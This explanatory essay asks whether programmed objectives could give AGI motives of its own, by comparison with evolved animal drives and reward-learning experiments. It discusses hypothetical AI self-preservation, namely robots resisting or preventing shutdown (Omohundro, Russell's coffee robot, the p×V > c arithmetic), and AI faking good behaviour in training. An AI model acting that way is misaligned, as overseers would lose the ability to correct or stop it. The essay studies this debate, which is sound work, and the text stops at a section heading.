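# Can a programmed objective give an artificial general intelligence motives of its own? The comparison with evolved drives

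## What is being claimed, and what do its words mean?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an artificial system that could do roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people do, not just one narrow task such as chess. Its builders have to specify an objective somehow, whether by writing down a goal, choosing a score for training to increase, or typing an instruction. Writers on AI have long disagreed about whether such an objective could give the machine motives in a fuller sense, meaning standing concerns that shape its conduct well beyond the current task and that may include goals nobody gave it. Much of the disagreement depends on a comparison with living things. Animals have hunger and fear because ancestors with these drives left more descendants than rivals without them, not because anyone programmed the drives in.

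A 2016 post on the strategy blog Defence in Depth put the question in nearly these terms. The author traced human motives to the need to stay alive long enough to pass on genes. An AGI would have no genes to pass on, the author argued, but it would have some function to perform, and "that mission itself would require it to preserve its autonomy". The author doubted that the result would look much like a human mind. A more confident version comes from *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They write that evolution could in principle have given people one overriding drive for descendants, so that they sought hot meals and sharper axes only as means to it, but people instead got a separate desire for hot meals. They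 expect something similar of AI systems as companies push them towards harder and harder problems.

### The argument in premises

Laid out in steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Natural selection has a single criterion of success, fitness: the expected contribution of an organism or a gene to later generations.
2. The creatures it produced have many lasting drives, and hardly any of those drives aims at fitness as such.
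3. An AI system also has a criterion of success, its programmed objective.
4. That objective acts on the AI system in a way relevantly like the way fitness acted on animals.
5. So an AI system may also come to have lasting motives, and these need not match its objective.

Natural selection has a "criterion" only in a figurative sense. Some variants leave more copies than others, but nothing evaluates them. If the word is understood this way, few people would dispute the first two premises in outline. Most of the argument's problems are in premise 4, which usually goes unstated.

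The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because it is qualified by "may" and doesn't specify what the machine would be motivated to do. A machine could end up with a lasting tendency to write tidy code and no interest in staying switched on. The claim that an AGI would want to survive therefore needs a further argument.

### Three things people call a programmed objective

Whether premise 4 is even plausible depends on what "programmed objective" means, and people use the phrase for three different things.

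A programmed objective can mean a goal that programmers write into a planner. A planner is a program that contains a description of some outcome, predicts what its available actions would lead to, and takes the action whose predicted result best fits that description. For example, the makers of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue built in the rules, the definition of a win and a way of scoring positions, and the computer searched ahead for good moves. In this sense, the objective is the system's goal as soon as the program runs. Evolution has no counterpart to this, because it never gave animals the goal of leaving descendants. The claim about a planner is therefore that one goal may lead to others. The comparison with animals gives that claim little support, so it depends on whether the extra goals follow from the first.

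Most current AI systems are not built like Deep Blue. They are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters, and training sets those numbers. The usual procedure is gradient descent. A computer feeds the network an example, compares the output with the wanted output, and condenses the gap into one number, the error. Calculus then gives, for every parameter, the direction in which a slight change would lower the error, and each parameter moves a small step that way:

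new θ = θ − η × ∂L/∂θ

Here θ is a parameter, L is the error, ∂L/∂θ is the rate at which the error changes as θ changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step a great many times. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, first learns by guessing the next word of human-written text. The error is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes how the parameters gradually come to encode the statistical regularities of language.

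Reinforcement learning suits tasks that have no model answer to copy. The system acts, something scores the result, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This score is called the reward. Gradient descent usually makes the adjustments in neural networks here too. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a simplified coding agent whose reward on each exercise is the number of tests its program passes plus a rating from a second model. That sum is a training objective, which is the second meaning of "programmed objective".

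In training, a "reward" is a number that determines how the system's parameters change. The word is misleading because it suggests a treat that the system looks forward to. The system may not come to represent the number, let alone pursue it. As Heylighen points out, a language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so ordinary use need not involve any reward.

A training objective resembles evolutionary fitness much more than a planner's goal does, because it shapes the system from outside. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, compares inclusive genetic fitness (fitness that also counts copies of a gene in relatives) to some combination of the specified goal and the reward process. It calls the analogy loose and lists confounding differences, including that evolution selects genomes, which build brains, which then learn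 values. The claim about a training objective is that training may establish something other than that objective inside the system.

Lastly, the phrase can mean an instruction that a user or operator types at run time, after training. In one test, the research group Apollo Research told a chatbot, "Your goal is to advance renewable energy adoption globally in the long term", and added that nothing else mattered, as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* Such an instruction doesn't change the model's parameters. It gives the model more text to respond to, and is far more like an order to an employee than an ancestral environment. The claim that an instruction gives an AGI lasting motives means either that the system derives further goals from the instruction, or that the instruction triggers tendencies that training had already put there.

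### Motivation, drives and goals

In the textbook chapter *Motivated behaviour*, Nikolaou and Crombag define motivation as an internal state that explains why we behave or learn to behave. The definition needs a little more detail for machines, where motivation is whatever in a system starts, directs and sustains its behaviour towards goals, including goals it sets for itself. A goal is an outcome that a system represents and selects its actions to bring about.

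The chapter's example of a simple regulating device, a thermostat, shows where these words begin to apply. A thermostat set to 21°C in a room at 18°C turns the boiler on, then turns it off when the room reaches 21°C. Something in the device starts and directs what it does. But it has only two responses and no representation of other ways to warm a room, and if the boiler fails it will not search for a heater. At most it has a goal in a very thin sense. A program that did search for a heater would have a goal in a richer sense, and there is probably no sharp line between the two senses.

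A drive is a standing tendency to seek or avoid some kind of state across many situations. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull used the word more narrowly, for the push that comes from deprivation. On his account, when the body departs from its balance, arousal rises and the animal acts until the balance returns. Nikolaou and Crombag regard this account as incomplete, since people also eat when they lack no nutrients. The broader sense also covers tendencies such as curiosity, which have no obvious deficit behind them. A goal such as getting dinner may end once it is met, but hunger returns the next day, wherever the animal is. The "lasting motives" in the argument's conclusion are drives, or goals that persist in a similar way.

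A final goal is one that a system pursues for itself, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps with another. The standard illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would seek metal only to make paperclips, and would stop seeking it if it found a way to make them without metal. Since the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote of "basic AI drives", many authors have used "drive" for what are really instrumental goals. The forum post *There is only one goal or drive* uses the two terms interchangeably when it describes an AI that seeks self-perpetuation in order to achieve something else. For the animal, hunger is not instrumental in this way, because it persists even when eating no longer serves a purpose.

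Some AI researchers define "motivation" minimally. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the word for a pattern of computation that favors actions predicted to lead to some result, which can be as simple as a closing bracket after an opening one. The essay presents this as a way to predict what a system will do, and doesn't assume that any distinct part of the network corresponds to a motive. An AI system could easily have motivations in this sense without having anything like a drive.

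### Why animals eat, and what makes them eat now

Biologists distinguish ultimate explanations, which are concerned with why a behaviour exists, from proximate explanations, which are concerned with how it works (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011, *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*). The biologist Ernst Mayr made the distinction influential. He held that the two kinds of explanation address different questions and do not compete (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, *Cause and effect in biology revisited*).

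The ultimate explanation of hunger, for example, is scarcity. Finding enough food was among the greatest obstacles to survival for most of human ancestry, according to Macmillan's *Hunger*, a section of a psychology textbook, so natural selection produced strong mechanisms for seeking food and weaker ones for stopping eating. The proximate explanation concerns blood, brain and taste. In rats, blood glucose tends to fall just before a meal. The proximate explanation need not mention descendants, or even health. "Not one man in a billion, when taking his dinner, ever thinks of utility", William James wrote in 1890, in a line that a Macmillan textbook reprints; he eats because the food tastes good.

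*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes a small simulation in which the two levels are easy to tell apart. A learning agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The agent learns by reinforcement from a separate reward, which depends on whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty, and never directly from its fitness. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and looked for the one that led to the highest fitness over a lifetime of up to 75,000 steps.

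The winning reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only, and positive rewards for not being hungry. It therefore penalised thirst, although thirst itself was not part of the fitness score. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one did the same. The size of the penalty also mattered, since some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time but produced lower fitness. So the ultimate explanation of this agent's trips to the water is that drinking makes eating possible, and the proximate explanation is that it had learned from a reward function that penalised thirst. The simulation clarifies this distinction, but it is weak evidence about how evolution proceeded, because Singh and colleagues found their reward functions by exhaustive search, not by breeding them.

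For an AI system, the training objective is part of the ultimate explanation. The coding agent's reward came partly from passed tests, which helps explain why it has the parameters it does, but doesn't settle what the agent aims for when it writes a program after training. It may represent a correct program and aim for that, or it may aim to pass tests or get a high reward, and these could look the same during training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on motivations, mainly argues that different motivations can produce very similar or identical behaviour in training but radically different outcomes in use.

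The word "ultimate" has two meanings, and the distinction matters more for machines than for animals. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends dropping the word because biologists use it for both a trait's history and its adaptive function. In animals the two usually go together, since a trait's function depends on its history of selection. For the coding agent, they can differ. Its designers wanted working software, but its training rewarded passed tests and good ratings, and a program can pass its tests without working.

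### Three routes, and two kinds of doubt

One way a system might get from an objective to a lasting motive is by reasoning. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it, and so will derive survival as a goal even if nobody supplies it. This reasoning starts from a goal the system already has, which may be a planner's goal or a typed instruction.

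Training can also produce motives, even if the system has never reasoned about what it wants. It makes rewarded behaviour more likely and gives more influence to whatever produced that behaviour. Training and reasoning can also combine. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the original model left out how a system's own reflection affects its motivations.

The remaining route is selection among AI systems. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that even if people oversee development, evolutionary forces will influence which AIs succeed and multiply and which fall out of use. Of the routes, this is the closest to natural selection and the least tied to a programmed objective. It favors whatever traits lead people to keep and copy one system rather than another, even if no designer specified them.

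Critics doubt the argument on two grounds that are easily confused. Some deny that the proposed mechanisms would give a machine the motives the argument predicts. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, also speaking to Quanta Magazine, objects that a person sent to fetch coffee does not start accumulating all the world's resources or guarding against every interruption, and she sees no good reason to assume that an intelligent machine would. Heylighen adds that users select AI systems for usefulness, which would not produce a desire for power.

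Others hold that whatever the routes produce would not be real motivation, because wanting requires a living body or something organised like one. Heylighen holds this view too, and grants present systems "acquired preferences" but not "inherent values". A model that reliably evaded shutdown without being prompted to would count heavily against the view that the routes fail. But someone who thinks wanting requires a living body could accept that result and still deny that the model cared whether it kept running. The practical stakes do not depend on settling that dispute. Mitchell remarks that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it were only playing a role.

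## How did natural selection give living things drives?

Natural selection favored animals that reproduced well, which led to animals that want food, safety, sex and social status. Whether an AI system might develop drives in a similar way depends partly on why selection produced these drives in animals.

### Why animals came to want food and not fitness

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that their offspring inherit the differences, and that the differences affect how many offspring they leave. A flood that drowns every fish at one end of a lake doesn't meet the last condition. The fish at the other end will leave more young, but not because they are built differently. For this reason Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, objects to equating natural selection with some individuals leaving more offspring than others. Those individuals must leave more because of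 a difference in design, so an animal's fitness is not the number of young it happens to have.

Suppose a mutation in a few small swimming animals strengthens the connection between a sugar sensor and the muscles for swimming forward. These animals reach food slightly more often, so on average they leave slightly more young. The young inherit the stronger connection, and after enough generations almost every member of the species has it. The mutation spreads because sugar supplies the energy needed to reproduce, but it changes only the animals' response to sugar, and no animal needs to represent its offspring for this to happen.

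Unlike a fixed response like this, a drive leaves open how the animal satisfies it. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of a man who opens his fridge and eats a slice of Swiss cheese. He inherited his hunger but worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by going to the fridge. This flexibility lets a drive serve an animal in places its ancestors never saw.

An animal that wanted only descendants, and ate as a means to having them, would have lacked the information it needed. An animal can learn that a berry is bitter because the taste follows within a second. It can't learn this way that a berry lowers its fitness, because selection in effect gives one result per lifetime, too late for the animal to learn from. The senses supply a huge amount of information at every moment, but *Learning and evolution* points out that it reflects only very indirectly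 how well the animal is doing.

The remaining option, reasoning about how to spread their genes, would have required animals to understand reproduction, kinship and the distant future, which none did when hunger evolved. A bigger brain would have been of limited help, because even a well-informed person could hardly say whether a quarrel with her cousin will raise or lower the number of copies of her genes two centuries from now. Reasoning is also slow, and an antelope that had to work out how a lion threatened its reproduction before running would usually be caught.

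Animals came to pursue proxies for fitness, things they could detect that tended to accompany it during selection, rather than fitness itself. Sweetness tended to accompany energy, and avoiding pain tended to limit tissue damage. Sexual desire led to offspring in animals that knew nothing about conception, though contraception now lets people act on the desire without having offspring. Status is a less certain case, but in many social species high-ranking animals get more food and more matings, which would favour a tendency to seek rank for its own sake.

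Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, summarized this by writing that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", a phrase that writers on AI have since adopted. An adaptation is a trait that spread because of what it did for earlier bearers, and an organism executes it by doing what the trait makes it do. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* reproduces a longer version of the passage, in which they add that selection cannot "see" an individual in a specific situation and tailor its behaviour to it. Selection can only have favoured tendencies that worked on average in past situations.

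Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) applies the idea to taste buds. Fifty thousand years ago, they led people to sugar and fat, which were scarce and vital. Taste buds have not changed, although calories in rich countries are now plentiful enough to do harm and bread lacks nutrients that leaves and nuts once supplied. Someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would eat a cookie only if they were starving.

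Yudkowsky compares the taste bud to a screwdriver. A designer made the screwdriver to turn screws, but the steel contains no representation of that purpose, and the blade won't reshape itself to fit a different screw. Similarly, the taste bud exists because a long series of ancestors liked sugar and reproduced. It is a sensor connected to circuits for learning, and today it may lead to overeating and fewer children. Only the sensor and its circuits are present in the person eating, not the ancestral history or the later consequences.

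The word "execute" can misleadingly suggest a reflex. Deep Blue executed instructions, but it also searched hard for winning moves. A hungry person may plan a meal for a week, borrow money for it and cross a city to get it. Tooby and Cosmides' point still holds, because the planning is aimed at the meal. But it matters for the comparison with AI that an agent can pursue a proxy intelligently, since a machine that merely had odd reflexes would not be a concern.

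### Is there a drive to survive?

Animals seem to have a collection of drives, each with its own triggers, rather than the single "survival instinct" often mentioned in discussions of AI. Hunger, thirst, pain and fear start and stop separately, and they can conflict, as when a thirsty antelope finds lions at the waterhole. The relative strengths of thirst and fear at that moment could be enough to settle the conflict, without the antelope comparing its chances of survival under each option.

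Breathing shows how narrow the proxies can be. A person dies without oxygen, but the urge to breathe comes mainly from a rise in carbon dioxide. Somebody who walks into a tank full of nitrogen goes on exhaling carbon dioxide normally, so they feel no suffocation and may pass out without warning. The proxy worked because low oxygen and high carbon dioxide coincided closely enough for nearly all of evolutionary history. A general wish to survive doesn't replace a missing drive. People born unable to feel pain want to live as much as anyone does and can understand that burns and fractures are dangerous, but they still injure themselves far more than other people.

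People also want to survive, and can give reasons, such as children to bring up or a book to finish. That desire depends on a concept of death, which infants and probably most animals lack.

Natural selection favoured survival only to the extent that it led to reproduction, and when the two conflicted, it favoured reproduction. When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, her barbed sting lodges in the skin and tears out of her body, and she dies. Workers seldom reproduce, but the sting protects a colony that contains the worker's mother, the queen, and the queen's offspring, which carry many of the same genes as the worker, so a fatal defence could spread. Pacific salmon stop feeding on their way upriver, spawn once and die. In *Evolutionary Psychology*, Cosmides and Tooby write that Darwin's theory also has to explain why animals use energy to attract mates when they could have used it to survive.

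So the comparison with animals, taken strictly, predicts that an AGI will tend to pursue whatever went along with success by its own criterion, not that it will want to survive. It would tend to stay in operation only if doing so had gone along with success and was something it could influence.

### Experiments with evolved rewards

Researchers have studied how drives such as hunger evolved by building small artificial versions of the process. They start from the fact that an animal can learn to keep behaviour that turned out well only if something in it registers which outcomes are good. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, observe that pleasure and pain are not features of the physical world that an animal could detect. If the animal learned how to evaluate outcomes, it needed an earlier evaluation to guide that learning, and so on backwards. To stop the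 regress, at least one evaluation must be innate.

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether such evaluations could arise with natural selection as the only feedback. Their simulated creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, walls, and trees for shelter. Each creature had two small neural networks. The action network turned what the creature sensed into a movement, and learning changed it throughout life. The evaluation network turned the same input into a single number for how good the situation was. Its parameters came from the creature's parents and stayed fixed until death. The reward for a move was the change in that number:

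reward = evaluation after the move − evaluation before it

Suppose a creature inherits a network that outputs 0.4 when a plant is some way off and 0.6 when it is adjacent. Moving up to the plant therefore produces a reward of 0.2, and learning makes similar moves more likely. A creature whose network outputs high numbers near carnivores will learn to approach them just as efficiently, and will probably have no offspring. Creatures with useful evaluations reproduced more, so their evaluations became common without anyone specifying that plants were good.

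Ackley and Littman compared creatures that could both learn and evolve with creatures that could do only one, creatures with fixed random networks, and creatures that moved at random. Populations that could do both were the most successful at surviving to the end of the simulation. But the paper gave few of the simulation's settings and no statistical tests. So in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world with published code. They ran each kind of creature 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps each time, and measured how long the whole population took to die out.

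| Kind of creature | Mean survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The combination again came first among these five, but its lead over learning alone was only about 61 steps, or 6 per cent. Evolution without learning did worse than moving at random, possibly because 2,000 steps gave selection little time to work. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tried creatures with short lists of adjustable rules instead of neural networks. With learning alone, these creatures survived about 74 steps longer than the neural creatures that had both learning and evolution. In this rebuilt world, then, the programmers' choice of architecture had a larger effect than inheritance did.

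Batali and Grundy point out that Ackley and Littman's creatures had another advantage. The evaluation network received the creature's own health and energy as inputs, which determined which creatures died and which reproduced. Selection only had to produce networks that rated more of both as better. Batali and Grundy removed such hints. Their worlds have sixteen states and four actions, and nothing in them has a label like "food". In the easiest world, each state is a four-digit binary number and each action flips one digit. A state with exactly two 1s raises fitness by one point, a state with three or four lowers it by one, and the rest have no effect.

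In some of these worlds, but not others, the agents evolved evaluations accurate enough for learning to increase their fitness. The successful evaluations tended to distort the world systematically, often in ways that made adaptive behaviour more likely. An evaluation can thus be useful because it is inaccurate, for instance if it steers the agent towards states from which it will learn something important.

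### A worked case: rewards for opening boxes

Singh and colleagues, whose simulation of thirst came up earlier, gave the idea of a useful inner reward an exact definition. For a given agent and a given set of environments, the optimal reward function is

r* = the r in R that maximises the average of F(h)

where R is the set of reward functions under consideration, h is the complete history of one agent's life while it learns from r, and F(h) is the fitness that the history adds up to. The average is over environments drawn at random.

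In their second world, the agent lives on the same grid as before, but with boxes in two corners instead of food and water. It can move, open a box or eat. When the agent opens a box, it is half-open for one step and then fully open, and any food inside escapes. To get a meal, the agent must therefore open a closed box and eat on the next step. A meal adds one to its fitness and ends its hunger for one step. At each step, an open box has a one in ten chance of closing.

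In the harder version of the experiment, the agent lives for 20,000 steps, but the boxes contain no food for the first 10,000, so nothing it does in that period can directly affect its fitness. A reward function based purely on fitness has two values, one for having eaten and one for everything else. During the first half of the agent's life, this function gives the same reward for opening a box as for walking into a wall, so the agent has no reason to learn one over the other.

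Singh and colleagues searched about 54,000 reward functions that depended on hunger and on the state of the boxes. In the best one for this version, a hungry agent receives −0.05 on an ordinary step but −0.01 when a box is half-open. An agent that is not hungry receives 0.3 with one box open and 0.5 with both open. Ten ordinary steps without food total −0.50. If the agent opens a box during those ten steps, the total is −0.46. This difference of 0.04 is the only difference in reward between steps in the first half of the agent's life, and it is enough for the agent to learn to open boxes.

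The learning rule spreads the effect to other actions. The agent keeps an estimate Q of how much reward each action in each state will lead to, and after every step it revises the estimate:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + 0.99 × best Q available in the next state)

Here α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Because the estimate includes 99 per cent of the best value available afterwards, a step that leads to a closed box gains value, then the step before it, and so on across the grid. The agent has the reward for half-open boxes from birth but learns the value of a particular path, which depends on which corners the boxes are in. Similarly, a person is born with hunger but learns to like a particular restaurant.

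When food appeared at the halfway point, agents with the best reward function collected it at nearly their full rate straight away. Agents with the best fitness-based reward first had to learn that opening boxes leads to food. Singh and colleagues describe the box-opening of the first half as play, motivated by curiosity and manipulation in the psychological sense of doing a thing for its own sake. That may be generous to an agent with so few possible actions, but throughout its life the agent tends to bring about a state that does not count towards its fitness score, and for 10,000 steps it does so with no gain in fitness. This tendency comes close to a drive in a minimal sense.

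### Why the designer's own objective can be the wrong reward

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that fitness itself is often not the best inner reward for an agent of limited ability, and that rewards such as hunger and curiosity may serve fitness better. They separate the designer's objective, by which the designer judges the agent, from the internal reward that the agent tries to maximise. Then they look for the internal reward that does best by the designer's objective.

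In their first experiment a simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid that forms three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it another appears at the end of a different one. The designer wants as many worms eaten as possible. The bird can see the worm, but it plans only a limited number of steps ahead, and the worst position on the grid requires a plan of eight steps. A bird that looks three steps ahead when the worm is six away finds that every plan yields nothing, so it moves at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore allowed a second term in the reward:

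internal reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second term is 0 for an action that it took one step ago, 0.5 for one from two steps ago, and almost 1 for one from long ago. With a = 1 and b = 0 the bird has the designer's own objective. With a positive b, it also prefers whatever it hasn't done lately, which makes it explore the corridors systematically until a worm comes within range of its planning.

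The extra term helped birds that planned an intermediate number of steps ahead, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning would have. It made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan, since no reward could guide it, or to a bird that planned eight or more steps ahead, since it already behaved perfectly on the designer's objective.

A second bird had no limit on how far ahead it could plan, but it could see a worm only when it was on the same square. With the designer's objective as its reward, it ate about two worms per 200,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 1,200. Although the designer's objective counted only worms eaten, the best internal reward was mostly for novelty, with a weight of 0.99 on novelty and 0.15 on eating. A bird with that reward ate about 14,900 worms, compared with about 23,100 for an agent that remembered where it had already looked.

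In a third experiment, the bird could not tell apart two squares inside a dark room. With the designer's objective, it kept entering and leaving on the same side because its faulty model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. A reward that penalised going to places the bird modelled badly made it take the long way round. This raised its catch from 0.014 to 0.090 worms per step, almost as many as the best route that avoids the room. The same kind of penalty worked in another world where a strong fan blew the bird backwards. Animals also tend to avoid what they understand poorly, and here a search for rewards that led to more worms was enough to produce this tendency.

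If a creature can't foresee the consequences of its actions far ahead, rewarding it for something nearer at hand can serve the outer criterion better than rewarding it for the criterion itself. Proxies are therefore not just a result of poor selection. This strengthens the comparison with AI in one respect, since a designer who cares only about results may have good reason to build in a motive that differs from the objective, or to let training find one.

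Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that the advantage disappears for an agent without limits, because such an agent could pursue the objective perfectly. In the first experiment, "without limits" meant planning eight steps ahead on nine squares. Any AGI in the real world would have limits, so proxies could still help it. Its limits might be very different from an animal's, and the useful rewards would differ accordingly. A motive also doesn't disappear just because it has stopped being useful. People still like sugar, for example, even though they understand nutrition far better than their ancestors did.

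### What the programmers supplied

The experiments are strong evidence for one part of the argument about AGI, which is that a process that scores only outcomes can give an agent lasting tendencies towards things the score does not measure. This does not require an immense span of time, living tissue or even breeding, since Singh and colleagues tried candidate reward functions one after another. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that this method does not scale to larger problems, but Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced it with many small adjustments to the reward function while the agent was running.

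In every case, though, the researchers had already written down the general form of the motives, and the search then set their strengths. Ackley and Littman gave their creatures an evaluation network and a rule that turned its output into learning. Singh and colleagues built agents that learn from a reward, and decided that the reward could depend only on hunger, thirst or boxes, so their search could not have found a liking for the left-hand side of the grid. Sorg and colleagues chose the novelty term because they expected it to help a short-sighted planner.

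Animals had no such help, and their reward systems evolved along with the drives that depend on them. An outer criterion can therefore produce the machinery as well as the settings, at least over hundreds of millions of years. A neural network usually starts training with no component for evaluating its own situation. For the analogy to hold fully, training would have to build something that does that job, and none of these experiments tested whether it could.

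## Can a given goal produce further goals by reasoning alone?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that a machine will have no drives unless its makers add them. They were replying to stories in which a computer kills people to save itself, as HAL does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Natural selection hardwired survival into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms, they wrote, but AI systems never went through natural selection and so "did not need to evolve a survival instinct". They concluded that a machine's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

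LeCun and Zador draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them. The desire to dominate therefore seems to depend on how animals compete for mates, not on how intelligent they are. LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal win a fight but do not give it the desire to fight.

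The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argued in 2015 that there is no reason to expect AI systems to work against human values and get around the safeguards people set, according to *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016).

These arguments are a good answer to the claim that intelligence brings a desire for power. But they don't settle whether a machine without a survival instinct could conclude by reasoning that it ought to survive.

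### The chess robot and the coffee robot

Omohundro (2008) claimed that a given goal can produce further goals by reasoning alone. He argued that without special precautions even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous, because it would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro (2016) explained the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. A robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. If more computers would improve its play, it should try to get them. If a new goal would lead it to play less chess, it should resist that goal. He thinks the same logic applies to companies and insect hives, and that it applies whether or not a system evolved.

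*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, from Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves it searches. This is true of Deep Blue, which searched only chess positions, none of which contained an off switch. More computing power would only have let it search more of them. Omohundro's argument therefore requires a planner that represents itself, its off switch and the people near it, and can act on all three.

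Omohundro expected powerful systems to become planners of this kind whatever their original design. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in 2008, uses the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could pay for one journey after another and end up where they started. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them, but only the ones that some competitor is currently exploiting. A machine that could inspect and rewrite its own program could look for all of them in advance, and Omohundro thought it would end up pursuing a single consistent set of preferences. He added the important qualification that it would do this only where the repair did not take too many resources. A system could therefore keep many small inconsistencies if they rarely did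 it any harm.

Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. He held that certain instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals, and so are "likely to be pursued by a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". His list consists of self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Bostrom agrees with LeCun and Zador that intelligence doesn't supply goals. He holds that an intelligent agent could want almost anything, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. He disagrees with them about what happens after somebody supplies a goal. Hinton has recently argued Bostrom's side, claiming that a machine would derive the goal of survival from the goals people gave it.

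The two sides argued directly in 2019, when LeCun shared the article on Facebook. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A nearby human has some chance, however small, of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell pointed out that nobody had given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

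LeCun replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He compared it to building a car without brakes. Zador questioned whether pressing the button was the best plan, since a robot that attacks people risks retaliation.

### When preventing a shutdown pays

Some simple arithmetic shows what they disagreed about. Suppose that finishing its task is worth V to a robot, that someone will switch it off first with probability p, and that the robot can prevent this at a cost of c. If it does nothing, it can expect (1 − p) × V. If it prevents the shutdown, it gets V − c. Prevention is the better plan when

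p × V > c

If the task is worth V = 10 and the probability of shutdown is p = 0.2, doing nothing has an expected value of 8. Preventing the shutdown yields 9 if the effort reduces the value by 1, and 7 if it reduces it by 3, so the robot will prevent the shutdown in the first case and ignore it in the second. If V = 20, the robot will prevent the shutdown even at a loss of 3, because the remaining 17 is more than the 16 it expects from doing nothing.

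In Russell's example, the robot loses nothing by pressing the button, so any chance of a shutdown is reason enough to press it. Zador objects that a real attempt could fail. Suppose people notice half of all attempts to disable the switch and turn the robot off whenever they notice one. An attempt is then worth at most 5, and a robot with a task worth 10 does better to leave the switch alone. LeCun's safeguards raise c, the loss from pressing the button. If the robot's goal counts harm to a person as a loss of 1,000, fetching coffee will never justify pressing the button. Both Zador and LeCun can accept the inequality, because Zador expects attempts to fail and LeCun expects c to be high.

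Russell did not think people could be relied on to write the right costs into the objective. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, after side effects appeared. Russell replied that Facebook had stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, yet it had given that objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun took the episode as evidence that people correct objectives when problems emerge. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. By this stage they were arguing mostly about engineering and how much risk is tolerable, and much less about whether a machine without instincts could have a reason to protect itself.

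LeCun claimed that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. As evidence, he said that orangutans, which live mostly alone, do not try to dominate one another. He is partly right that subgoals are weaker, because preventing a shutdown is never worth more to the robot than p × V, the probability that it would otherwise be shut down times the value of its task. But when shutdown is otherwise certain, p is 1 and the subgoal is worth as much as the whole task. The orangutans are weak evidence because an animal that lives alone has little to gain from dominating others, so the inequality would not predict dominance there either.

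### A theorem about most goals

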